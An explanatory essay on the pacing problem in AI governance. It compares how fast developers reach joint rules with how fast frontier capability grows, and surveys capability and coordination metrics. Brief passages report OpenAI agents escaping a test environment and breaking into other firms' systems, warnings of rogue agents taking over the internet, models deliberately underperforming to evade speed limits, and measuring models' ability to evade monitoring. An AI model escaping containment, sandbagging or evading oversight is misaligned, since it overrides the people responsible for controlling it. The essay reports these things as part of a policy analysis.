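# Can AI developers learn to coordinate faster than the capability race advances?

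## What it means to treat coordination as a rate

Coordination in AI development means that two or more developers or governments adjust what they do because the others do the same. For example, they might all submit their models to outside tests before release, or all stop training stronger models for a year. One can ask whether the parties would accept such an arrangement, what it should contain, and how long it would take to bring about. The time matters because AI systems keep improving while the parties talk, so terms that were adequate when proposed may be inadequate when they take effect. Treating coordination as a rate means asking how quickly the parties can establish joint rules and comparing that with how quickly the *frontier*, the most capable AI systems at a given date, advances.

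### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

Only a few companies build frontier systems. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) puts the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) at the top. Chinese developers are behind them, but their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

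Leading figures at all four American companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026, beginning with an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In theory, any of the companies could slow down at any time. Martin thinks they see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where each of two parties does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

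*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs for two rivals, A and B. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
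| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

For a company, the 4 stands for customers and investors. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after the September statements. For a country, the 4 stands for military and economic advantage. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that America cannot pause because China won't. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as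 much as their companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed more than that, projects that had not slowed would overtake them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this table to attack it. They think racing seriously risks catastrophe even for the winner, and that being first may not let anyone dominate the rest. They therefore lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 and the payoff for racing alone to 3. With those numbers, neither side gains by racing if the other holds back. But a party that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (1 against 0), so each needs some assurance about the other. An agreement that both can check would supply it, even if the parties dislike each other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, recalls Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's definition of arms control as cooperation between potential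 enemies.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (December 2025), a paper on coordination failures, observed that voluntary pauses were failing to materialize. There have been some since then. OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, and Anthropic has put off pre-training (the first, large-scale stage of training) for its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. So a developer that holds back alone evidently doesn't always get the worst payoff in the dilemma, at least when it is near the front of the race and holds back for only a few weeks or months. Neither case is much evidence about what would happen if a developer held back for a year while a rival caught up.

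### Why a late agreement is of little use

An agreement protects against a danger only if it takes effect before the danger arrives. A limit on training applies to future training runs, not to models that already exist, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. Amodei warned in his September essay that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. That estimate may be far too early, but if it were right, a treaty concluded in two years would come eighteen months too late to prevent the takeover.

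Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, however, that the risks of AI could materialize at several stages of development rather than only once. A rule that comes too late for one danger may still be in time for the next, provided the first was survivable.

### Amount, speed and capacity

The *amount* of coordination at a given date is the set of joint rules in force, including whom they bind, what they require and how strictly. Its *speed* is how fast that set grows. Suppose two industries each have ten joint rules, but one took forty years to reach them and the other took four. They have the same amount of coordination, but only the second industry's speed would be much help against a fast-moving problem.

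*Coordination capacity* is the stock of institutions, measurements, legal powers and verification tools that let parties make a joint decision and keep to it. A government can fund inspectors, or work out how to count the chips in a data centre, before anyone has settled what the inspectors should enforce. Capacity restrains nobody by itself and may go unused, but it shortens the time needed to reach agreement later. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for this kind of capacity. They wanted the tools for slowing down, which they said the world lacks, but did not ask for a slowdown.

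The September weekend shows why the distinction matters. Public agreement among the four companies went from slight to nearly complete in nine hours. Coordination barely increased, since no company had yet changed its training plans in response to the others, and capacity did not change at all. But Amodei then committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If both companies follow through, this will count as a small amount of coordination, reached within days.

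### Counting doublings

To compare the two speeds, let L be the number of months from a rule's first formal proposal to the day it becomes binding, and let d be the number of months frontier capability takes to double on some chosen measure. Capability then doubles L/d times before the rule binds, growing by a factor of 2^(L/d).

Suppose, for illustration, that L = 24 and d = 6. Capability then doubles four times before the rule takes effect, reaching 16 times its level when talks began. The table shows how this result changes with the inputs.

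| Case | L (months) | d (months) | Doublings from today until the rule binds | Capability then, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks begin today | 24 | 6 | 4 | 16 times |
| The parties agree in half the time | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 times |
| Capability grows half as fast | 24 | 12 | 2 | 4 times |
| Talks began a year ago | 24 | 6 | 2 | 4 times |
| Half the time and half the growth rate | 12 | 12 | 1 | 2 times |

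Shortening L, lengthening d and starting earlier each reduce the factor from 16 to 4 here, but they require the parties to do very different things.

L depends heavily on what the parties are trying to agree on. Amodei ranks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible international deal, followed by shared testing before release, and then a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Negotiators in a hurry can choose an easier but weaker deal, or they can rely on capacity that someone built beforehand.

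Lengthening d means slowing the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for this "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to an article in Lawfare on coordinated pauses, alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) also lags behind capabilities, so a slowdown would help researchers as well as diplomats, which a quicker treaty would not. The difficulty is that developers must already have coordinated to slow down together, while a developer that slows down alone is back in the top right-hand cell of the payoff table. The way out, if there is one, is to start with a modest slowdown that the leaders can tolerate and use the extra time to reach a larger agreement.

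The doubling time, d, can change during the talks. If capability doubles every six months in the first year and every three months in the second, it doubles six times and grows by a factor of 64. This is a realistic concern because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Each doubling also applies only to a particular measure, such as the length of task a system can finish. A score sixteen times as high on one measure does not mean sixteen times the danger, which may jump at a single threshold or hardly change.

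L/d also leaves out the risk that changes in technology make a rule less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve markedly from month to month while major legislation usually takes years, and it gives an example of the problems this can cause. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or compute. Developers have since learned to get better results by spending more compute when a model answers a question. A threshold based on training compute may therefore miss some of the systems it was meant to catch, however promptly it comes into force.

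### The pacing problem

Legal scholars called this mismatch the "pacing problem" well before the current AI boom. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, citing Gary Marchant and colleagues (2011) and Lyria Bennett Moses (2007). Marchant argued that legislators write statutes as if the world will stand still, and that the institutions that could revise those statutes were getting slower. For example, in 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to suspect that at least half of all chemicals would do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't change the law until 1996.

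Marchant saw two remedies, slowing the technology or making the law more adaptable. Based on history, he thought a slowdown was very unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value. AI has both kinds of value, yet in 2026 the people building it were asking to slow it down.

In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a structured survey of experts on European AI policy, one respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". On this view, regulation sets out the values that new technologies must conform to, so it doesn't need to keep up with them. That seems right for rules that specify an outcome. A ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon, for example, makes sense at any level of capability. The view is less convincing for rules that specify a technical quantity, as most limits on the pace of development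 will.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) restates the pacing problem for AI. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He thinks the first government responses are at least a year out of step with the technology. He gives no method for that figure, so it is best read as an informed impression. With the hypothetical six-month doubling time, a year would be two doublings.

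The essay is more useful on why starting earlier is hard. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them, and that a law written then might have missed the main risks while imposing pointless work. Drawing on experience with the company's own voluntary safety policy, he thinks that under a rigid list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort could easily go to items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks never made the list. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, intervention is possible but nobody knows what to intervene against, and by the time they know, change is difficult.

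Building capacity first is a partial answer, because much of it is useful whichever danger appears. Amodei describes the policies Anthropic backed in those years, including transparency laws and export controls on chips, as ways to keep options open and prepare to react quickly later. He also says they were not enough, and by June he wanted mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for the government to have the power to block their release.

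Coordination has no accepted unit, which makes it hard to support any claim that it is speeding up. Joint rules differ in whom they bind, how tightly, and whether anyone checks compliance. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots that run on general-purpose AI models, proposes some indicators, including how long information takes to reach regulators and how long institutions take to respond, but it leaves testing them to future pilot projects. L avoids the need for such a unit only by ignoring what an agreement contains, so a voluntary promise and a treaty with inspections have the same L if each took two years.

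## How fast frontier AI is advancing, and how that speed is measured

The six-month doubling time in the examples above was an illustration. Published estimates range from about three to nine months, depending on the quantity measured. One of the main measures of AI capability has no doubling time because its scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius, has no meaningful zero.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

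Researchers usually test AI models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark is informative for only a few years. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. Judged by MMLU alone, AI progress would seem to have nearly stopped, and companies no longer report the score.

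The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method for comparing exam candidates who sat different papers. In its basic form, the method assumes that

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Epoch fits all the Cs, Ds and a's together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Not every model has to take every test, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, points out. Some models have taken both an old,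 easy benchmark and a new, hard one, and their results link the two.

Only the difference between C and D matters in the formula, so Epoch has to choose the scale's zero and unit. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. On that scale, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 154. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11.

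In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the frontier had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives Epoch's figure as 16.6, so the estimate seems to depend on the data and period chosen. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise 28 points during a 24-month negotiation, which is the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

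The index is an imperfect measure of speed. It reflects only skills that have benchmarks, and its wide error ranges for older models (115 to 133 for GPT-4) make past speeds uncertain. It also covers mostly released models, while the frontier includes unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on the company's own version of the index. So the frontier was probably already above 174 when Epoch published that number.

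### Task time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's capability as a length of time, called its time horizon. METR times skilled people doing software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

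METR estimated in 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time at about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Over a 24-month negotiation, the horizon would grow by a factor of 11 at the earlier rate and by a factor of 48 at the revised one.

Errors in METR's human times, its figures for how long tasks take people, affect the doubling time much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for such errors. For example, some people had failed at the tasks, and METR had estimated the length of tasks that no one had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times, about as large as the differences between individuals, would shift every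 horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would barely affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line without changing its slope. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the slope, but this possible bias remains untested.

Even a 10% error in the estimated doubling time compounds over a long negotiation. Over two years, capability on this measure would grow by a factor of 74 if the true doubling time is 10% shorter than 4.3 months, and by a factor of 34 if it is 10% longer.

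Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but it needs a lot to make the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours. Longer horizons also take more work to measure, since somebody has to spend days on each new task to establish how long it takes. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

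### Compute

Compute is the easiest of these quantities to count because it consists of physical chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Gan's model of a pause assumes faster growth, with a doubling every six months.

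The stock of installed chips can grow at a different rate from quarterly chip sales. Suppose that companies sold 100 units of computing power last quarter and that the installed stock is 300 units. If quarterly sales double every nine months, the next four quarters add about 126, 159, 200 and 252 units. The stock ends the year at 1,037 units, about 3.5 times its starting size, while quarterly sales have grown only 2.5-fold. If the stock had started at 1,000 units, it would have grown only 1.7-fold. A treaty that limited new chips would leave installed chips in place, so the parties need to know whether a growth rate describes sales or the installed stock.

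However, compute is a poor guide to capability because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses that number to define a frontier model.

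### How much of the research AI does

Automated AI research, in which AI designs and trains AI systems, could shorten all the other doubling times. Three groups published measures of it in autumn 2026.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Claude models. OpenAI instead counted completed tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

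Neither percentage has a stable doubling time. OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%. Both companies also assess themselves, and they use different methods, so the figures don't show which company is further along.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) directly compares AI models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though this trend is based on a short period and only eight tasks.

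Choosing experiments better doesn't speed up a whole laboratory by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interprets METR's recent evidence as showing that extra AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research so far. Davidson thinks this refutes economists who expected a compute shortage to prevent any gain, though a shortage could still set in later.

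### Why the speeds differ

| Measure | Recent rate | Change over 24 months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 28 points |
| METR time horizon | doubles in about 4.3 months | 48 times |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | doubles in about 9 months | 6 times |
| TasteVal research efficiency | doubles in about 3 months | 256 times |

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. When Epoch AI compares the index with METR's measure, it takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line like the index's. In the table, one doubling of task length corresponds to about five index points, so the 28 points and the factor of 48 in task length could describe the same progress.

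Other differences between the measures are real. Chips are an input to AI progress, while the other measures are based on results, which also reflect better methods. TasteVal covers one skill that developers have strong reasons to focus on, while the index averages over many. Even two broad measures can give different dates and sizes for a speedup in progress. Epoch AI finds that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, while the time horizon's growth rate rose by only 40%, in October of that year.

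Negotiators also need to know whether the pace is still rising. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic followed in late 2025. The overall frontier tracks whichever company is ahead. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), METR's chart of Anthropic's internal index has a recent trend of 29 points a year. That is about twice Epoch's rate for the industry, though the comparison is loose because the two indices use different benchmarks. If Anthropic's jump came from a training method that OpenAI had already adopted, it needn't happen again, but if it came from Claude doing Anthropic's research, the next model could bring another. The index can't show which explanation is right,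 since both predict a steeper line.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and as people themselves became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

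Such a limit needs a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one eight days earlier. A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen before. If the model gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

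log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

For a text of two tokens:

- Model A gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39, and its perplexity is 4.
- Model B gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 0.69)/2 = 0.69, and its perplexity is 2.

Lower perplexity is better. Model A predicts as well, on average, as a model that always divides its probability evenly among four tokens. Log-perplexity is the same as pretraining loss, which developers try to minimise during pretraining.

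Pachocki argues for tracking how well models predict, because most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Log-perplexity, OpenAI's measure of this, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

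*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. Whether developers have time to agree on a limit at 0.70 therefore depends on how long the new rate continues.

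The new rate may not last. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base model (the product of pre-training alone) for its flagship models for 18 months and improved them through later training. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI then fixed its pre-training problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This account of a delayed catch-up fits the public record well. The measurement is also open to question. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. The capability indices show no matching break in 2026. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how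 well they use a long output. Perplexity would not capture that difference because it scores one token at a time.

Perplexity still has advantages as the measure on which to set a limit. Developers track it during pre-training, so they could stop a run when it reached the agreed value. It has no ceiling like the one that made MMLU useless. It also reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which a limit on compute would miss.

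### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, the base model's loss does not cover gains from later training. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can greatly improve the model without changing the base model's loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan's main evidence concerns OpenAI's models. The last column adds Epoch's public scores.

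| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch's public scores show the same pattern, which matters because Anthropic's index relies mostly on the company's private benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on that group. On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, but none of that progress shows up in the loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are a milder example, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

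The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. A developer could change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Even honest developers can't compare their numbers at present, since each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A common test text held by an outside auditor would make the numbers comparable, but it wouldn't stop developers from making their models underperform on purpose.

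Finally, Kaplan thinks a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that don't behave as intended. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

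Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit might achieve despite the first problem. The study predicted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, using each one's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point trend for the best open-weight models. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% range from 35% to 75% of the current speed. That slowdown would still help negotiators a good deal. But the developers in the sample were free to improve their pre-training, and developers under a limit would put more effort into everything else.

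### What a limit could rest on instead

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability score after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check these measures, which could support Amodei's proposed waiting period between models.

These measures are closer to the dangers, but they are harder to turn into a number rivals would accept. A developer can score a model's capabilities only after building it, and could hide some of its ability by testing it badly. Epoch's index also shifts as Epoch adds benchmarks, so the parties would have to freeze a version of it or trust whoever updates it. Time horizon estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is too imprecise for a strict threshold. There is no common method for measuring research automation, although it bears most directly on whether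 the race will speed up. Each additional measure would also lengthen the talks.

Perplexity may work better as a trigger for outside testing than as a limit. In Kaplan's view, a model's loss usually gives a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is powerful, and an agreement could require outside testing of any model whose loss falls below a set value. The agreement would also need a separate test to catch models like o3, which can be more capable than their loss suggests.

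## How coordination is measured

Coordination has no accepted unit, but researchers have measured parts of it. Four parts are worth keeping separate:

- *Reach* is the share of frontier developers, or of the compute they use, that an arrangement covers.
- *Depth* is how much the arrangement constrains them. The shallowest kind is a declaration, such as that AI should advance more slowly. Deeper are a specific promise, then a limit that outsiders check, and finally a binding rule with penalties.
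- *Compliance* is how much of what the parties promised they actually do.
- *Time to agreement* is the L of the earlier examples, from first proposal to binding rule.

Improving one of these measures can make another worse. A vague promise is easier to sign and keep than a precise one, so it tends to raise reach and compliance but lower depth.

### Reach

The simplest way to measure reach is to count companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which risks would lead them to restrict or stop a model. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

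That puts reach at 60% of signatories, but the signatories are not the same group as the frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, covers nine leading companies. Seven signed at Seoul, and only five have published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed but haven't published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

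Counting companies also gives Cohere, a small developer, the same weight as OpenAI. The share of compute covered would be more informative for an agreement on pacing, since one large developer outside the agreement could keep the race going.

### Depth

METR compares the twelve frameworks by recording which elements each contains. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing models, and eleven cover protecting model weights from theft. Nine state conditions for halting a release, but only eight state conditions for halting development. The most demanding Seoul promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if signatories couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Only eight of the twenty signatories had written down when they would stop developing a model.

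*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the same twelve companies and grades how strong each element is, which METR doesn't do. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while the median was 18% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

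The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since nuclear safety has had decades to mature. A fairer comparison may be the peer ceiling, which Stelling and colleagues define as the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company scores 50% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10% and 50%, each averages 30%, but their peer ceiling is 50%. For the real companies the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median. Developers could therefore deepen their commitments considerably by agreeing to rules that at least one of them has already accepted.

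Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors do. If each company may relax its safeguards once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, one careless release can allow all of them to do so. This is a kind of coordination that lowers safety standards.

Their method has weaknesses. A company can score well for having thresholds even if it sets them too high to matter. The scores also depend on judgement, although the team published its reasoning for all 780 of them. And SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

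### Compliance

The most detailed study of compliance covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

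The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the final scores depend quite a lot on judgement.

A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some companies may therefore have met commitments on which they scored zero. Other scores are probably too high. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but many got full marks because they make no audio or images to watermark. All sixteen companies also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a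 government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed a company's behavior. All sixteen companies report what their models can do, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. Detecting coordination would require knowing what each company would have done without the promise.

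The paper's average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the table of results. The difference comes from one company's score. The text lists Palantir among the companies with 0%, while the table gives it 100%. Readers can trace the discrepancy because the paper prints every score. Some machine-written wikis give precise figures for "racing intensity" with no traceable data behind them, so those figures shouldn't be used as evidence of how hard companies are racing.

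The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments after the February 10, 2025 deadline. None got higher than a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Each grade combines compliance (whether the company published a framework) with depth (how good the framework is).

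A company can also improve its compliance by promising less. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and that the company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. Someone who checked only xAI's compliance with its current framework would miss the change.

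### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute combines these measures and others into a single grade. For its July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

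The table sets its results beside those of the two earlier studies. The index runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | White House commitments met (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall index score (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
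| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

The two studies rank companies similarly, but their scores are far apart. OpenAI met 83% of the White House indicators, yet its own framework scores only 33% for strength. The studies looked at different promises, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that companies can keep undemanding promises fairly well.

The index's most important finding for coordination is that depth has decreased. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases citing what competitors do. All four were among the eight companies that METR had credited with conditions for halting development. Withdrawn promises count against the speed of coordination, so for pledges to pause, that speed was probably negative in early 2026.

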